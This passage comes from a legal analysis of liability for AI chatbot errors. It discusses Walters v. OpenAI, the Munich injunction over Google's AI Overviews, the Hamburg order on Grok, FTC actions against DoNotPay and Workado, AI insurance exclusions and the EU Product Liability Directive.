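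The first of Cason's three grounds was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. ChatGPT had warned him that it couldn't open the link and that its knowledge stopped at a date before the lawsuit began. OpenAI's terms of use also warned of mistakes, and Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT sometimes made things up.

The second ground was fault. A defamation claimant in Georgia has to show at least ordinary negligence, meaning less care than a reasonable publisher would take. Walters offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing such errors, and Walters did not try to rebut this. Walters argued instead that OpenAI was negligent to release a chatbot it knew would produce false statements. Cason replied that this would be strict liability,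 not negligence.

Because Walters was a public figure on gun rights, he also had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or probably false. AEI, a Washington think tank, quotes Cason's finding of no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known this about the answer Riehl received.

The last ground was damages. Walters admitted that the false statement had not harmed him. He had also not requested a correction, which Georgia law requires before a claimant can recover punitive damages.

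Any one of these grounds would have been enough for OpenAI to win, so the ruling doesn't establish that warnings or precautions alone would have saved it. The damages ground is the most secure because it rests on Walters's own admission. The negligence finding is a much weaker precedent because only one side produced evidence. The law professor Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, considers the claim so poor that other companies can learn only a little from its failure. Other courts also don't have to follow a Georgia trial court. According to the ABA Journal, Walters's lawyer said afterwards that they were considering their options, but no appeal seems to have followed.

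### How much a warning is worth

Walters had objected that OpenAI was behaving like a neighbourhood gossip who starts each story with "I don't know if this is true or not". In a brief quoted in Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025), he argued that libel law would look very different if a few disclaimers were enough. AEI also predicted before the ruling that if judges accepted OpenAI's argument about warnings, nobody could win a defamation case against a company that displayed enough of them.

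Cason's reasoning doesn't go that far, because it concerned a reader "in Riehl's position". Riehl had the real document, long experience of ChatGPT's mistakes and a warning about this particular link. Someone who asks the imaginary shop's chatbot about a sale coat has none of these. The line "AI can make mistakes" under the chat window gives the customer no reason to doubt one answer more than another. A message such as "I couldn't find the page on sale items" would be far more useful, because it identifies what may be wrong with this answer.

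A deployer also weakens its warning if it advertises the chatbot as a reliable source of answers. The judges in Munich made much the same point about Google.

### Google's AI Overviews in Munich

AI Overviews are summaries that Google's search engine generates from web pages. On January 20, 2026, a search for a Munich publisher's online shop together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested, produced an overview that began with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices. Another search six days later gave a similar result. The overviews connected the publisher with companies it had nothing to do with and accused it of trapping customers in subscriptions. Both cited a law firm's warning that concerned a different business and did not mention the publisher.

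The publisher and a related company complained on February 2. Google answered the same day that it couldn't process a complaint sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they filled in. A search on February 10 still produced much the same text, and on February 24 Google asked for more information. The companies went to court and on May 28 obtained a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that can be issued on limited evidence before a full trial. The judgment, LG München I (2026), bans most of the statements and threatens a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach.

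Google argued that it only displayed other people's information, so it had to act only when someone pointed out an obvious violation. German courts apply that rule to ordinary search results. But the judges treated the overview as Google's own statement because it had its own wording and structure, gave its own advice to customers, and connected businesses that none of the linked pages connected. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considers the error ordinary but this theory of liability unusual.

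Google also argued that sensible users can see the links and know not to trust AI blindly. The court accepted that this might be true, but a company is normally still liable for a false statement that readers could disprove by further research. The judges compared the overview to a newspaper headline, which can defame someone in the eyes of people who never read the article. The overview made sense by itself and contained no hint that it might be unreliable. The judges added that the overview would lose much of its value if users had to check every link.

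Air Canada made almost the same argument about its linked policy page and lost. A visible warning inside the overview might have helped Google a little, because the court mentioned that there was none. It would still be a weak defence, because the court's main reason would apply with or without a warning.

By the time of the hearing, the overviews had changed, and one version included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. Like Aesthetify's filter, these changes did not remove the legal risk of repetition, because Google had not signed an undertaking and the old statements might reappear.

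Google told The Decoder that it disagreed with the ruling and planned to appeal, and described the errors as "specific and narrow" (*Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable for AI-generated search overview*, 2026). *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) also reported the plan on June 15. No appeal decision seems to have appeared since, so the ruling is still a provisional lower-court decision.

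### The Hamburg order on Grok

A Hamburg court had already reached a similar result in September 2025, when it banned a statement by Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, in a preliminary injunction (LG Hamburg, 2025). In August 2025, Grok had posted from its own account on X that Campact, a German campaigning association, received a large share of its money from the federal government. Campact denied receiving any state funding, and xAI did not respond when the court gave it the chance.

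The order is barely three pages long and deals with the AI in a few sentences. The judges found that xAI had adopted the posts as its own by presenting them on its account. They also rejected the idea that users don't take an AI's posts as factual claims, reasoning that users would if anything give Grok's statements more weight because Grok described them as based on facts. It is unclear whether the order is final.

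### When precautions reduce liability

The argument that a control reduces the deployer's liability rests on four premises:

1. The law asks whether the company was at fault.
2. The control addresses the kind of error that occurred.
3. The control worked as designed.
4. The deployer can prove this from its logs.

"Worked as designed" has to include cases where the control missed the error, because there would usually be no lawsuit if the control had caught it. The imaginary shop's groundedness check is designed to catch 80% of wrong answers, so it is working as designed when it misses one in five.

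The biggest difference between the two cases was whether the claim required fault. Georgia requires at least negligence, so OpenAI could defend itself by pointing to its efforts. The Munich publisher requested only an injunction, for which fault was irrelevant, as it was in the Aesthetify case. Google could therefore have lost even with an excellent check, though the same check could save it money later if the publisher sought damages or a court considered a fine.

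Much of OpenAI's evidence concerned its general work on reducing hallucinations, which had little bearing on the specific problem of ChatGPT inventing summaries of documents it couldn't open. The warning about the link was directly relevant to that problem. The Munich judges said that Google could have compared the overview with the web pages it was based on, which is a groundedness check. This would have had a good chance of catching the invented connection with other companies, because no source page supported it.

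But the injunction also covers claims that the publisher was impossible to reach by phone and did not unlock digital content that customers had paid for. Google cited customer complaints on review sites, and the court banned both claims because anonymous reviews don't prove that an accusation is true. A groundedness check that used those reviews as sources might well have passed them, so the deployer would need a stricter rule about which sources can support an accusation against a business.

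In Georgia, the control did not really work as designed. ChatGPT responded correctly to the link at first, but generated a summary after Riehl persisted. A software rule blocking summaries of any linked page the system had not opened would have prevented this, but Cason had no evidence that a reasonable publisher would have used one. Google's complaints process performed worse, since the first address could not handle a complaint and a similar text was still appearing eight days later.

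OpenAI had uncontradicted expert evidence, and the record of Riehl's conversation showed the warnings he had received. Google could prove that its overviews had changed, but the judges noted that it had not shown that it or its AI had checked the disputed statements in any way. A deployer that logs the result of each check is better placed to prove its precautions, but it also needs a record of the version and threshold in use at the time, and the test results that justified the threshold.

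Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. A control can be relevant, work as designed and leave perfect records, yet still fall short of what a reasonable company would have done, as with a check that catches 5% of wrong answers. The argument also needs the premise that the control was good enough. The court in Walters v. OpenAI did not test that premise because Walters offered nothing to compare OpenAI's precautions with.

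Goldman also sees a problem with the comparison, because OpenAI is so large that it more or less sets the industry standard and will probably always meet it, while a smaller company may not. A small deployer is better off measuring its own error rates and being able to explain its choices in terms of the cost of further checks than relying on what the largest developers do.

### Can a control increase exposure?

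Some lawyers might advise a company not to add warnings or filters, because both give the other side evidence. On this view, a warning shows that the company knew its chatbot made mistakes, and a filter shows that it could prevent them. The Hamm court drew the second conclusion from the filter Aesthetify added after the complaint.

The argument based on knowledge of errors failed in Georgia. Walters used OpenAI's awareness of hallucinations against it, but Cason held that a publisher is not negligent merely because it knows it can make a mistake. The argument based on the power to prevent errors is more serious, but a deployer doesn't avoid it by leaving out the control. The Munich judges did not need an existing check to find that Google could have checked the overview. It was enough that Google had the source pages. Any deployer whose chatbot uses retrieval also has the source documents,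 and usually far fewer of them than Google.

The shop's check also reduces the number of wrong answers that reach customers from 200 a day to 40, if the shop withholds everything it flags. For the check to increase the shop's total liability, each remaining wrong answer would have to cost more than five times as much as before. A log alone seems unlikely to raise the cost that much.

The objection does have force when the company learns of a particular falsehood and does nothing. If Walters had sent OpenAI a complaint and ChatGPT had gone on repeating the accusation, his argument for actual malice would have been much stronger. A check that flags answers without blocking them creates a similar problem, because the log fills with warnings that nobody acts on. A deployer should therefore keep any flag-only trial short and decide beforehand who will read the flags.

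### Proposals for specific precautions

In a 2023 article, *Large Libel Models?*, the law professor Eugene Volokh suggested two precautions a careful AI company could take. Its software could search for the source of every quotation before the user sees it, and withhold quotations that don't seem to exist. The company could also block a specific falsehood about someone once that person reports that its model is generating it. A company that took neither precaution might be negligent.

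A customer-service chatbot's quotations are easy to check, because it has few documents and the software only has to look for an exact match. This check would stop the chatbot from attributing an invented sentence to the returns page, but not from giving the wrong answer about the coat, because that answer can quote the general 30-day rule word for word.

Blocking after notice would have made no difference in Georgia, where Walters never asked for a correction. In Munich it might have helped from February 2 onwards, but only if the software recognised the same accusation in new words. A crude filter can also block too much. In late 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT broke off its answer when it was about to include certain names, including those of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, and Jonathan Turley, an American law professor, about whom it had earlier generated false accusations. This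 also blocked true statements about the two men and statements about anyone else who shared their names.

In Zeran v. America Online (1997), a case about messages posted by users, the US Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit warned that liability after notice would encourage companies to remove anything that drew a complaint, whether or not it was true. A chatbot operator would have the same incentive, and a fraudster could complain about accurate warnings to get them removed. The problem is smaller for the shop, because it can check a complaint against its own returns policy.

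In *Bots Behaving Badly* (2023), the legal scholar Nina Brown instead proposes treating defamation by a chatbot as a problem of product design, so that the claimant could win by pointing to a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the risk. According to Law360's *Amicus Warns Against Immunity, Lays Out Path Forward In ChatGPT Defamation Case* (2025), a technology law clinic at New York University urged Cason to take a similar approach and ask whether OpenAI could have used a design that prevented the false statement. The software rule about unopened links is the obvious candidate for such a design.

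However, American courts have usually refused to apply product liability to written content. In Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons (1991), two people who became seriously ill after relying on a mushroom guide could not recover damages from its publisher. Brown's approach would also require expert evidence about alternative designs, which an ordinary claimant may not be able to afford. In *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023), Peter Henderson, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Mark Lemley warned courts to consider which technical designs their rulings encourage. If courts penalised only false quotations, for example, developers could avoid liability by having their models paraphrase.

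Of these proposals, blocking after notice seems the most useful for deployers, provided that a person checks each complaint and the software tests for meaning and not just for a name. It applies when a company has the fewest excuses, after it has been told of a problem.

### DoNotPay and claims without testing

Regulators can act without waiting for an injured customer to sue. DoNotPay, an American company that sold legal help by subscription, advertised its service as "the world's first robot lawyer". In September 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that the company had not tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer, and had not hired any lawyers to check. DoNotPay settled, and the final order in early 2025 required it to pay $193,000 and notify past subscribers. The order also bars it from claiming that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it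 has evidence.

The FTC objected to an advertising claim that DoNotPay had no evidence for. The company needed to test its chatbot because of what it had promised, not because of a general duty to test chatbots. A shop that describes its chatbot as "an assistant that can help with common questions" needs much less evidence than one that promises "always accurate answers on returns".

A company's evidence must also support the specific accuracy claim it makes. In 2025, the FTC took action against Workado, which had advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that the detector was right only 53% of the time on general text. A deployer that repeats a supplier's accuracy figure without testing the chatbot on its own customers' questions takes a similar risk.

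### What insurers exclude and what they test

A standard general liability policy in the United States covers defamation as part of "personal and advertising injury". Since January 2026, insurers have been able to add generative AI exclusions drafted by Verisk, a company that writes standard policy wording. One version removes cover for defamation and similar claims, and a broader one also removes it for bodily injury and property damage. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a wider exclusion for professional and directors' liability policies, which applies to almost any use of AI and to claims about inadequate AI procedures or training.

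Under an exclusion like that, even excellent controls give a deployer no extra cover. A customer's purely financial loss from a wrong answer usually falls under a professional liability policy anyway, so the deployer has to read the exclusions in both policies.

Some newer policies do take account of controls. In 2025, the Canadian company Armilla began to offer insurance for AI errors through underwriters at Lloyd's of London. Armilla first assesses the AI system, and the policy pays when performance falls below the assessed level. If the imaginary shop bought such a policy with a tested error rate of 2%, a rise to 5% would mean 500 wrong answers a day and might trigger a payment. The shop would still bear any losses from the 200 wrong answers a day it started with. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, links insurance to a standard called AIUC-1, which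 requires repeated outside testing for hallucinations and unsafe tool calls.

A deployer also has to keep the controls it described when it applied for insurance. In 2022, the insurer Travelers sued to cancel International Control Services' cyber insurance policy, alleging that the company had misstated where it used multi-factor authentication. The company agreed to the cancellation. A shop that told its insurer about a groundedness check and later switched it off to speed up replies could face the same argument.

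### The new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive does not cover purely financial loss from a wrong answer. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. It expressly treats software as a product, and claimants don't have to prove fault. But it compensates only for death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, for damage to property, and for the destruction or corruption of data. Under its preamble, pure economic loss cannot trigger liability by itself. The directive would therefore not cover Moffatt's extra airfare or the price of a coat that a customer can't return. Customers can still rely on national contract, consumer and negligence law for such losses.

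If a pharmacy's chatbot wrongly told a patient that two medicines were safe to take together and the patient became ill, the injury would be a kind of harm the directive covers, and resulting lost earnings could be recoverable too. The patient would still have to show that a product was defective, and according to the preamble, information is not a product. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar view of the old directive in 2021, in a case about a newspaper column that advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader suffered a toxic reaction, but the court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot company would cite that case, and the patient could reply that the defect lay in the software that generated the advice. Courts have not yet settled the question.

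Such a claim would normally be against the developer, although a deployer that sells a chatbot under its own name or substantially modifies it may count as the manufacturer. Taking care is not a defence in itself, but output validation could help show that the software was as safe as the public was entitled to expect. The company would also have a strong reason to produce its logs, because a court must presume a defect if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to.
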